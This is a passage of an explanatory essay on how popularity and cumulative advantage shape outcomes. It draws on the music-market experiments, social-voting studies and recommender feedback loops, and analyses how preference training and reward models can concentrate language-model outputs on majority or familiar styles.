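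Experiment 4 supports this explanation. All three of its influence worlds showed download counts and sorted the songs by them, but the download rate was 20.1% with the true ranking and about 17.3% with the inverted one. Seeing counts can't by itself explain that difference, and the most likely reason is that the true ranking led people to better songs. The inverted rankings initially led people to worse songs, yet the download rates were slightly higher than in the independent world. The recovery of the best songs might explain this, or high counts might have made people slightly more willing to download songs.

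The five-point gap in experiment 3 is harder to judge. Download rates varied more from song to song than in experiment 2, so a change in the mix of songs could have had a larger effect. Testing whether that explains the whole gap would require comparing the same song's download rate with and without visible counts. For "This Upcoming Winter" in experiment 1, 31% of listens led to downloads in the influence worlds and 27% in the independent world, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One song is too few to tell, but Salganik's files contain the same figures for all 48.

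Krumme and colleagues are probably right that popularity mainly changed what people heard, although it may also have had a smaller effect on what they liked. In preference training, a rater who compares two answers sees both, so the music experiments give little reason to think the rater would favour a style merely because it was popular. They give more reason to think that popularity affects which options people get to judge.

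### Did early accidents last?

In one world of experiment 1, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, which made the market unusually equal for a while. By the end, its Gini coefficient was 0.33, similar to those of the other worlds. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that accidents favouring less appealing songs usually fade too.

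His argument depends on the same condition as the urn models. A less appealing option keeps its lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choices went to A. If the next people compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, perhaps 55% will choose A. That is strong social influence, but 55% is less than 95%, so A's overall share falls. Later people then see weaker support for A and choose it less often.

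Van de Rijt found this pattern in several well-known studies. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, participants who heard a group unanimously give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line repeated that answer 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%. In a later experiment by Goeree and colleagues, participants could see earlier guesses but not the right answer. When about 90% of those guesses were wrong, participants made the same wrong guess 77% of the time. People followed the crowd in both cases, but they gave the wrong answer less often than the crowd had, so the error weakened.

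False leads also shrank in the inverted music worlds. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped download counts, the swap had favoured the less appealing song, and in all 20 that song's lead shrank in both worlds. Among the later half of participants, the song that had originally been most popular got 75 downloads in one world and 99 in the other, while the song that had taken its place got 74 and 58. This is compatible with the finding that most songs' false popularity became real, since a false lead can win a song extra downloads even as it shrinks.

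For experiments 1 and 2, van de Rijt compared each influence world's ranking with the ranking by appeal. In experiment 1, the average correlation rose from 0.63 for the first half of downloads to 0.78 for the second half, almost exactly the 0.79 that a sample of the same size from the independent world would produce. In experiment 2, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75. One of the eight worlds in experiment 2 moved the other way, with a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere staying ahead of the song that came first in all the others. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete, which is fair for experiment 1 but too strong for experiment 2.

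Salganik and Watts thought that longer experiments would have produced similar results, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because van de Rijt looked at the order of the songs, while unpredictability measures differences in their shares. A song can rank first in every world but get 8% of the downloads in one and 20% in another. When Krumme and colleagues ran their model of experiment 2 for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, unpredictability fell only from 1.2 points to 0.8. In simulations without social influence, it almost disappeared. If the model is right, luck can still affect how big a hit becomes long after the better songs have moved ahead.

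Van de Rijt then ran an experiment to see whether an inferior option's lead would disappear completely. 5,068 people recruited online chose between two options on each of seven topics, which included wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. Without information about others' choices, between 31% and 41% picked the less popular option, A. In the main test, the screen showed how many people had supposedly chosen each option, starting with about 93% for A. About half of the first 100 participants chose A, and the proportion then fell. By the end, the more appealing option was ahead on all seven topics.

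These pairs were close, but each had a clear favourite. When two options are nearly equal, a small influence may be enough to keep the less appealing one ahead. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) finds that people are often drawn to an option because it has more than half of the choices so far. Lock-in can occur when this pull is stronger than the difference in appeal, but the better option recovers when the pull is weaker. This kind of lock-in would usually favour an option only slightly less appealing than its rival.

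Van de Rijt did find lock-in to less appealing options when popularity also controlled exposure. In this version, the computer picked two earlier choices at random and offered the participant only the options it found there. If both were A, the computer recorded another choice of A automatically. With A at 93%, this happened in about 86% of draws, and only 13% produced a real choice between A and B. If s is A's current share and p is the proportion who pick A when they have a real choice, A's expected share of new choices is

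s² + 2s(1 − s)p

This is larger than s whenever p is above one half. Limited exposure therefore can't by itself turn a minority preference into a growing lead, but it slows the correction and keeps the visible counts lopsided for longer. A locked in on two of the seven topics. Among participants with a real choice, 54% picked A on the candidates topic and 55% picked A on the choice between environmental measures. The 54% result was narrow, at less than two standard errors above half with 550 participants. On the other five topics, most people still chose B.

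Pairs of answers sampled from a language model are made up in the same way as these draws. But van de Rijt's computer counted each matching pair as another vote for the leader, while a pair in which both answers use bullets doesn't count in favor of bullets over prose.

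## Does one round of preference training favour popular styles?

When a modest majority of ratings favour a style, one round of preference training can make the model use it almost exclusively. This doesn't require cumulative advantage, because no rating affects any other. People who compare the reference model's answers are much like listeners in the independent world of the music experiments, who could not see what others had chosen. The concentration comes from how training converts a fixed set of ratings into shares of the model's output.

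### How training enlarges a majority

Suppose a model can answer in style A or style B. The reference model uses A in a share q of its answers, and the trained model uses it in a share s. The goal of training is to find the s that makes this as large as possible:

s × r(A) + (1 − s) × r(B) − β × [s × ln(s/q) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

As s rises, average reward grows at a constant rate, r(A) − r(B). The penalty grows at the rate β × [ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(q/(1 − q))], which is zero when s equals q and increases without limit as s approaches 1. The best s is the one at which the two rates are equal:

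s/(1 − s) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A, meaning its share divided by B's, by a fixed factor. With any number of styles, the same calculation gives

new share ∝ reference share × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Under the Bradley-Terry rule, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the number of raters who choose A divided by the number who choose B. If 60% choose A, that ratio is 1.5, and the factor is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

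| β | Factor | A's new share, starting from 50% | A's new share, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 96% |

The bulleted answers in the earlier example started at 30%, and a β of about 0.32 would raise their share to 60%. In practice the penalty is usually weaker. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the bottom row of the table is the most realistic.

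*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option the reference model uses keeps some share after training of this kind. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few kinds, but this is true only in the strict sense that no option's share falls to zero. With β at 0.01 and A and B starting at equal shares, B would appear in about one answer in 400 quadrillion, even though 40% of raters prefer it.

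The formula describes where training is heading, but a real model may be well short of that point when training ends. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the formula assumes a model flexible enough to produce any mixture of answers and a training process that finds the best mixture. Developers also often stop training early.

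The jump to 98% happens when raters disagree about the same request, or when the reward model doesn't distinguish between kinds of request. If everyone instead prefers bullets for 60% of requests and prose for the other 40%, bullets still win 60% of comparisons, but a model that can tell the two kinds of request apart will use bullets for about 60% of requests.

### Luck in a close vote

Unlike draws from a Pólya urn, the comparisons in one-round training are independent, and their order doesn't matter. If 60% of people prefer A, B has less than a 2% chance of winning most of 100 comparisons, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning most of 1,000. A developer who repeated the process with new raters would almost certainly get the same winner.

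The exception is a near tie. If 50.5% of people truly prefer A, 1,000 independent comparisons put B ahead about 38% of the time (counting half of the ties). A small β then magnifies the sampling error. Starting from an even split with β at 0.1, A's share would be 55% if the sample matched the population exactly, but an ordinary sampling error of 1.6 percentage points could lower it to 39% or raise it to 70%. With β at 0.01, the same error could put A's share anywhere from about 1% to nearly 100%.

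Chance can therefore decide the winner of one round, but more data removes its influence. With 100,000 comparisons, B would come out ahead less than 0.1% of the time. In a Pólya urn, more draws would not remove the influence of chance in the early ones. A style that wins a close vote by luck is also about as well liked as the one it beat.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave a similar explanation of how success can be very unequal without depending on luck. He argued that small differences in talent can bring large differences in income when audiences regard several mediocre performances as a poor substitute for one outstanding one, and when technology such as recording lets a performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. The best performers then take much of the market even if every listener judges independently, and the same people would become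 stars if history ran again.

Preference training with a small β resembles Rosen's market, since using the winning style in one more answer takes no extra resources. But listeners with unusual tastes can buy other records, while a model trained on everyone's ratings gives the minority the majority's style unless they ask for something else.

### Preference collapse

Besides ratings, the formula includes how often the reference model uses each style, and Xiao and colleagues show that this can outweigh the ratings. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference model uses B in 99% of its answers. With β at 1, the trained model still uses B in 98.5%. If the reference model never uses A, neither does the trained model, however much people like it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores a preference that many people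 hold. It can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with related measures of departure from the reference model doesn't solve it.

Changing β doesn't solve this either. A large β keeps styles close to the shares they had before training, and a small one exaggerates the raters' majority. In this example, a β of about 0.08 would produce the 60% that matches the raters, but a style that started from a different share would need a different β.

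Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by generating two answers to each of many requests with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that the imbalance comes from differences in length. A model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive word fragments, so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

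This is weaker evidence about styles than about individual answers. A style's share is the total probability of all the answers in that style, and there may be millions of them. A particular bulleted answer can be a thousand times less probable than a particular prose answer even if the model uses bullets half the time.

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, preference matching, drops the comparison with the reference model and instead rewards variety directly. The new goal is average reward plus entropy, where entropy is a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. With two styles, the best split is then

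s/(1 − s) = exp(r(A) − r(B))

so a style that 60% of raters prefer gets 60% of the answers, whatever its share was before. They prove that no other bonus of this general type achieves an exact match, apart from additions that don't affect the result.

The method produced gibberish when applied directly. Perplexity, which is normally low for natural text, was more than 2,300 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues think this is because nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the reward model has not learned to score nonsense reliably. Their revised version rewards variety only among outputs to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the old penalty for the rest.

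The revised version reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, or about 29%, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, or about 41%. The Llama figures are for β = 1. At β = 0.1, which is closer to normal practice, the best setting cut the mismatch by only 13%. The revised version also had drawbacks in the main Llama comparison, where perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 word fragments to 254. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by that measure the model's output became less varied, even though the method was designed to protect minority preferences.

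### Separate control of variety

Slocum and colleagues are more concerned with the majority that training creates than with the model's existing habits. In their example, a model answers a multiple-choice question about how best to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. If the reference model has no preference, training with β at 0.1 leads the model to choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. With two options and an 80–20 split, it chooses the majority's option 99.9999% of the time.

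They trace the problem to the fact that the penalty does two jobs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence equals cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model gives answers that the reference model considers improbable, minus entropy. In standard training, β sets the strength of both, so a developer who weakens the model's ties to its reference also weakens the incentive for variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, w:

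average reward + w × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best shares are then

new share ∝ (reference share)^(β/w) × exp(reward/w)

The method is the same as standard training when w equals β, and the same as the original form of preference matching when w is 1 and β is 0. If w is 1 and β is 0.1, an even start and a 60% majority lead to a 60% share, compared with 98% under standard training with the same β. The method also limits the influence of a lopsided reference model. If that model uses B in 99% of its answers, A ends up with about 49%.

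Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second explanation is more accurate when training enlarges a majority. Without a penalty, even a 51% majority would get 100% of the output, and at a β of 0.1 the penalty is still too weak. The penalty is responsible when the loss of variety comes from habits inherited from the reference model.

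The experiments with Soft Preference Learning used versions of Mistral-7B, another small language model. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the model trained with standard DPO often named the doctor Amelia, while the model trained with Soft Preference Learning produced a wider range of names and plots. Developers usually add variety by raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible next word fragments more even. On all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature.

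Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems, where a model that tries different approaches is more likely to succeed. The new method beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems when given 128 attempts. It also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a better guide to its accuracy. But standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and quality fell when the weight on entropy was high. The best results came from a compromise between standard training and matching the raters exactly.

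Matching the raters' split exactly can be undesirable because some disagreement is error. In the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of this may have been random noise. If the 40% who chose B were tired or careless, a model that uses A 98% of the time is closer to what people want than one that uses it 60% of the time. Concentration is a loss only to the extent that the minority actually preferred B. The formula can't distinguish real preferences from errors because it uses only the proportion of raters who chose each answer.

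*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other remedies. One keeps high-quality but rare answers in the training data, and the other rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### A preference for the familiar

So far, A could have been any style that most raters like. The Matthew effect would require styles to gain because they are already common. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence of this in one-round training. The paper proposes that people have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. It cites psychological research showing that people like things more after seeing them often and find statements more convincing when they are easy to process.

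Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. As a stand-in for how typical each answer was, they used its probability under a language model that had not undergone preference training. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

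If reward equals quality plus t times the logarithm of the reference model's probability, the best shares become

new share ∝ (reference share)^(1 + t/β) × exp(quality/β)

Suppose a reference model chooses between two equally good jokes, telling the first 60% of the time. Without typicality bias, training doesn't change the split. If t equals β, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 69%. With an exponent of 5, it rises to 88%. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per word fragment and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

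An exponent above 1 resembles the strongly reinforced urn, in which a leading colour gets more than its share of new balls, except that the formula applies only once. Raters' sense of what is familiar comes from what they have read before, and their choices during the round can't change it. Typicality bias gives more common styles a larger advantage, but whether that advantage can compound depends on later rounds.

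Zhang and colleagues may also overstate the bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful. Part of the estimated weight on typicality could therefore reflect quality that the correctness score didn't capture.

Users can get back at least some of the variety lost in preference training without retraining the model, because it can still produce the less typical answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. They estimate that this recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before preference training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking for all the answers without their probabilities works about as well.

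### Overused words

Chatbots' vocabulary is a good place to look for small preferences with large effects, because words are easy to count. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. One was the base version, and the other had gone through preference training and other tuning. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it also used 813 of those more often than they appeared in the real abstracts.

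To test whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, since AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. The participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the words.

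If that preference is real, it could be enough for one round of training to favour a style. With β at 0.1, a 52.4% majority would multiply the style's odds by 2.6, raising its share from half of all answers to 72%. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it appears. In their main test, Juzek and Ward treat all 4,039 ratings as independent, though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would be an even split. That analysis implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

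"Nuanced", the word that increased most, also fits the explanation poorly. Only 46.6% of ratings favoured the abstract with more of the overused words when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing and marked it down. Raters a few years earlier might have liked it, but the experiment doesn't show that they did, and the other tuning could also have contributed to the increase.

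### Reward models that exaggerate

Training follows the reward model's scores, which can differ from what raters want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared these judgments with the scores of four reward models trained on the same widely used dataset.

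People preferred the longer version of an answer in 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For versions with added jargon, the figures were 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models also overrated vague answers that touched on many points without explaining any of them. But they scored versions with lists and other visible structure higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people preferred them.

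Bharadwaj and colleagues found a likely source of some of these errors in the training data. In comparisons where only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Those answers may often have been better for other reasons, but a reward model trained on such data can easily learn to favour the jargon itself. When the researchers changed the jargon and tried to keep everything else the same, most people disliked the jargon.

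A mistake of this kind can make a style dominant even though most people would rather not have it. This differs from enlarging a real majority because the dominance doesn't come from popularity among raters. The mistake would recur in every rerun that used similar data and remain until someone collected new comparisons.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the worse answer had the overrated feature. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the rate at which the models favoured longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the rate at which they favoured jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. Scores on a general test of reward models dropped by only about 0.9% on average. But when the researchers used the same method on structure, which had needed little correction, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

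### Popularity absorbed before any rating

A model can also favour popular things because they were common in the text it first learned from. Scientific citations are a useful example because they showed the Matthew effect long before language models existed. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references from memory. It produced 274,951 references, and a little over 40% matched real publications.

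About 90% of the real references GPT-4o suggested were among the 10% most cited papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate for the references that the papers' human authors chose. Leaving out the invented references could bias this comparison towards papers that GPT-4o can reproduce accurately. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited actual references, and the suggestions still had more citations. Newer models show a similar tendency. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real references suggested by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with field medians between 50 and 100.

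The simplest explanation is that famous papers appear more often in the training text. If so, scientists' past citations have given these papers a large reference share, from which preference training starts. With a large β, the papers would keep most of their lead even if raters didn't care which papers a model cited. If raters like familiar names, the lead would grow.

Models may also favour some papers for reasons other than fame. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment in which eleven models selected citations from random sets of papers. The models cited some papers far more than chance would predict and persistently ignored others, even when the abstracts were blinded. Experts who did the same task showed no comparable pattern. Being cited never affected which papers the models saw next, so there was no feedback. The models seem to have had a stable preference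 for certain papers based on their abstracts.

None of these citation studies can separate what a model learned in pretraining from what it learned from ratings. Algaba and colleagues tested GPT-4o after it had been through preference training. A cleaner test would be to ask the same model for references before and after preference training, much as Juzek and Ward did for word use.

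## Can earlier popularity affect the ratings a model learns from?

Past popularity can affect new ratings in two ways. Raters may see how other people voted and follow them, or they may only be shown options that are already common. In the music experiments both happened, because visible download counts also influenced which songs people listened to. In preference training, raters seldom see anyone else's votes, but the answers they see depend on what the model already tends to write.

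### What raters see

Lambert reproduces several screens that people use to rate answers, including an early one that Anthropic used for paid workers, a ChatGPT screen with two answers side by side, and a page from the Allen Institute for AI with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing models, choose between answers from two unnamed models or declare a tie. None of these screens appears to show a count of other people's choices.

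Like listeners in the independent world of the music experiments, these raters don't see other people's ratings. Each answer would have few earlier ratings to show them, because a model writes a new answer each time and usually only a few people rate it, whereas a song keeps its download count from one listener to the next. A useful tally would have to count votes for a style, such as bulleted answers.

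### What one extra vote does

Discussion sites such as Reddit show users earlier votes. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much these influence later votes on a similar, unnamed site. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither.

According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an extra up-vote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. An extra down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also attracted enough up-votes to cancel them out. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiments, suggested that users' general habit of voting positively on the site might explain the difference. The up-vote effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about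 economics, IT, general news or "fun".

The site sorted comments by how recent they were, so an extra vote couldn't move a comment up. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of seeing a score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the extra votes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, but changed the proportion of up-votes among the same groups of users. He concludes that changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect. This goes further than Krumme and colleagues' account of the music market, in which popularity affected only which songs people heard. But an up-vote takes little effort and may be little more than a friendly gesture, so people's votes could change more easily than their preferences.

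Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, where a higher score usually does bring a better position. They added votes at random to some of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own votes.

| | Effect of an extra up-vote on the average final score | Effect of an extra down-vote |
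|---|---|---|
| Comments sorted by time (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No clear effect |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant effect | −37% |

Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility. They think down-votes hurt comments so much because Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, and one down-vote could push a new comment out of sight. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they did not record the comments' positions. The averages also depend heavily on a few high-scoring posts, since most posts ended with a score of 2 or less.

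### Preference data from public votes

Some preference data comes from people who could see earlier votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit for training reward models. It contains 385,000 comparisons between comments that answer the same question, taken from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. Stanford NLP's larger *SHP-2* has more than a million comparisons and adds Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers also vote in public.

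Early comments have more time to collect votes, so a higher score doesn't always mean that readers preferred a comment. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one comment appeared at 9 a.m. and has 40 points, and another appeared at noon and has 90. SHP includes this pair and labels the noon comment as preferred, because it scored higher despite having less time. If the scores were reversed, the 9 a.m. comment's lead might be due to its extra three hours, so SHP would leave the pair out.

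This rule removes the simplest advantage of being early, but it leaves others. A late comment that happens to get a few quick up-votes can move up the page, where more people see it and may be swayed by its score. The SHP documentation acknowledges the effect of visible scores, citing Muchnik and colleagues, and warns that models trained on SHP may not work as well where people vote independently.

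On Reddit, however, early down-votes seem to be the bigger problem for comments. SHP partly avoids this problem by requiring both comments to have at least 2 points. This excludes many comments that an early down-vote buried, although some of them may have been good answers. The timing rule may also introduce a bias, since the preferred comment is always the later one. If later comments tend to be longer or to respond to other people's points, a reward model could learn to favour those features.

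Stanford's documentation recommends using only pairs with a large gap in scores, such as two to one, because they give a stronger signal. A reward model trained on such pairs predicted most held-out pairs more accurately. But the held-out pairs also came from public votes, and a large gap can result from an early lead that attracted more votes. The test therefore can't show how well the model would predict independent votes.

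Luck of this kind affects individual comments much more than styles. If chance decides which of two comments becomes popular, the winner will use bullets in some discussions and plain prose in others. If bulleted comments would win 60% of pairs on their merits, but chance decides 20% of pairs, bullets win 58% overall, so luck slightly reduces their lead. Visible votes would help bullets as a style only if early voters consistently favoured them and later voters copied the early ones.

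A model trained on SHP can't have influenced the votes it learns from, because the dataset uses only posts made before 2023 and comments that people wrote. A feedback loop would require developers to keep collecting new votes on sites where people post the models' answers.

### Clicks exist only for what people see

Recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products that a website shows each user, are the clearest example of popularity affecting ratings through exposure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the system selects what people see, they react, and their reactions become its new training data. People can click only on items they see, so a missing click may mean that someone disliked an item or that the system never showed it to them.

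Suppose a website shows film A 9,000 times and gets 900 clicks, and shows film B 1,000 times and gets 150. Film A has six times as many clicks, but people clicked on B more often when they saw it (15% of the time, compared with 10% for A). A system that ranks films by total clicks will keep ranking A above B.

One remedy is to divide each film's clicks by its chance of being shown. Film A filled 90% of the slots, so its 900 clicks count as 1,000. Film B filled 10%, so its 150 clicks count as 1,500, and B ranks higher. This weighting becomes unreliable for items that the system rarely shows. If an item has a 0.1% chance of appearing, a single accidental click counts as 1,000, and an item that never appears has no clicks to weight.

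Another remedy is to show some items at random, so that all of them have a chance to be seen. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment in which Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg asked people to rate posts that appeared in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings, whereas sorting by popularity gave inconsistent results. But random order can show people a lot of dull content, which may drive them away.

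### Simulations of retraining

Researchers studied this loop in recommender systems before chatbots became common. The 2020 survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* cites several simulations in which popular items became more popular and unpopular items became less popular.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes to compare single and repeated training. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, influenced by taste and the item's position in a list. They tested four common kinds of recommender, a random one, and an ideal one given every user's tastes. They trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, in one version of the simulation, and retrained them at every step after the tenth in the other.

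The researchers measured how alike users' choices became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders trained once, the overlap was slightly above the ideal level at first but soon returned to it. When the recommenders trained repeatedly, all except the random one made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified. Users who were worse off than under ideal recommendations tended to overlap more with their partners.

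Because tastes never changed, exposure must have caused the extra similarity. But the two versions differed in more than retraining. The recommenders that trained once had five times as much initial data from users who had not yet received recommendations. These recommenders also couldn't recommend items that appeared after training, and users could choose each item only once, so the recommenders' influence would probably have faded anyway. In a preliminary test, weighting the data made repeated training less homogenising and more useful to users.

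Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tested three recommenders, starting with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users chose films from their recommendations, and the system added those choices to the data and trained again. With all three recommenders, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the share of the catalogue that anyone saw fell. The recorded tastes of women, who had contributed a quarter of the ratings, changed more than those of men.

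These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because a simulated user's chance of choosing a film depended only on its position in the list. Users could not reject a popular film they would have disliked. In van de Rijt's experiments, people's own tastes usually weakened a false lead, but this simulation could not reproduce that correction. Mansoury and colleagues also argue mathematically that popularity must keep rising, but their argument assumes that recommended films are always more popular than those already in the data.

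### Theorems about newer recommenders

Many newer recommenders use the transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyse simplified versions of these recommenders and prove two theorems about popularity. The theorems do not measure what happens in a chatbot.

One theorem concerns attention, the weight that a transformer gives to each past item when it predicts the next one. If attention merely followed frequency, an item that appeared twice as often would get twice as much. Han and colleagues show that it can get more. Training adjusts common items more often, so they gain higher scores early on, and the network then converts differences between scores into ratios by taking exponentials. If two items fit the current context equally well, and fit it better than average, the theorem implies that

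attention ratio / frequency ratio ≥ about exp(c × (p₁ − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the items' frequencies, and c is larger when training lasts longer or the items fit the context better. For example, if the frequencies are 20% and 10% and c is 4, the right-hand side is about 1.5, so the item that is twice as common gets at least three times as much attention.

In an urn, an advantage that grew faster than a colour's share let the leading colour take over. The theorem doesn't show that this happens in recommenders, because it covers only one training run. It also assumes that later training doesn't undo the early advantage. Han and colleagues cite other research to support this assumption but say a general proof is difficult.

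The other theorem concerns services that make choices for their users, such as a music app that plays the next song automatically. Each round of training combines N human choices with choices made by the previous model, which may number more or fewer than N. The new model then copies the proportions in the combined data. Han and colleagues prove that concentration, measured as the probability that two choices drawn from the model are the same, rises with each round.

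The rise in concentration can be tiny. In the proof, each option's expected share stays the same, so concentration comes only from chance deviations. Suppose people are evenly split between two songs and each round combines 1,000 human choices with 9,000 by the model. The proof's formula implies that a song's share typically differs from 50% by 1.6 percentage points after the first round and eventually by 1.9.

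Even this increase depends on reusing the same 1,000 human choices in every round. The proof does this, although the paper describes the choices as fresh. With 1,000 new human choices in each round, the typical deviation would fall after the first round, from 1.6 points to about 1.1, so new choices each round would be enough to prevent growing concentration in this model.

The two theorems also don't combine into a single account of runaway popularity, because according to the attention theorem a model can exaggerate differences in frequency, but the retraining theorem assumes it copies them exactly. In addition, a song that plays automatically counts as a choice in the data, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't count as a preference until someone rates it.

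### Exposure when people compare answers

Exposure has a different effect when people compare answers, because a pair in which both answers use the same style doesn't count in that style's favour. Suppose a model uses bullets in 95% of its answers and a developer collects 1,000 comparisons. Only about 95 of them will compare a bulleted answer with a prose one. If 60% of people prefer prose, they should choose it in about 57 of those comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry rule will give prose the higher reward even though it is rare.

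A common style therefore gets no extra votes from being common, but evidence about its rivals becomes scarce. If 60% of people prefer prose and the model draws the two answers in each pair independently, the chance of a misleading result from 1,000 comparisons changes as follows:

| Bullets' share of answers | Pairs with bullets against prose | Chance that bullets win most of them |
|---|---|---|
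| 60% | 480 | Almost zero |
| 95% | 95 | About 2% |
| 99% | 20 | About 13% |
| 100% | 0 | No evidence |

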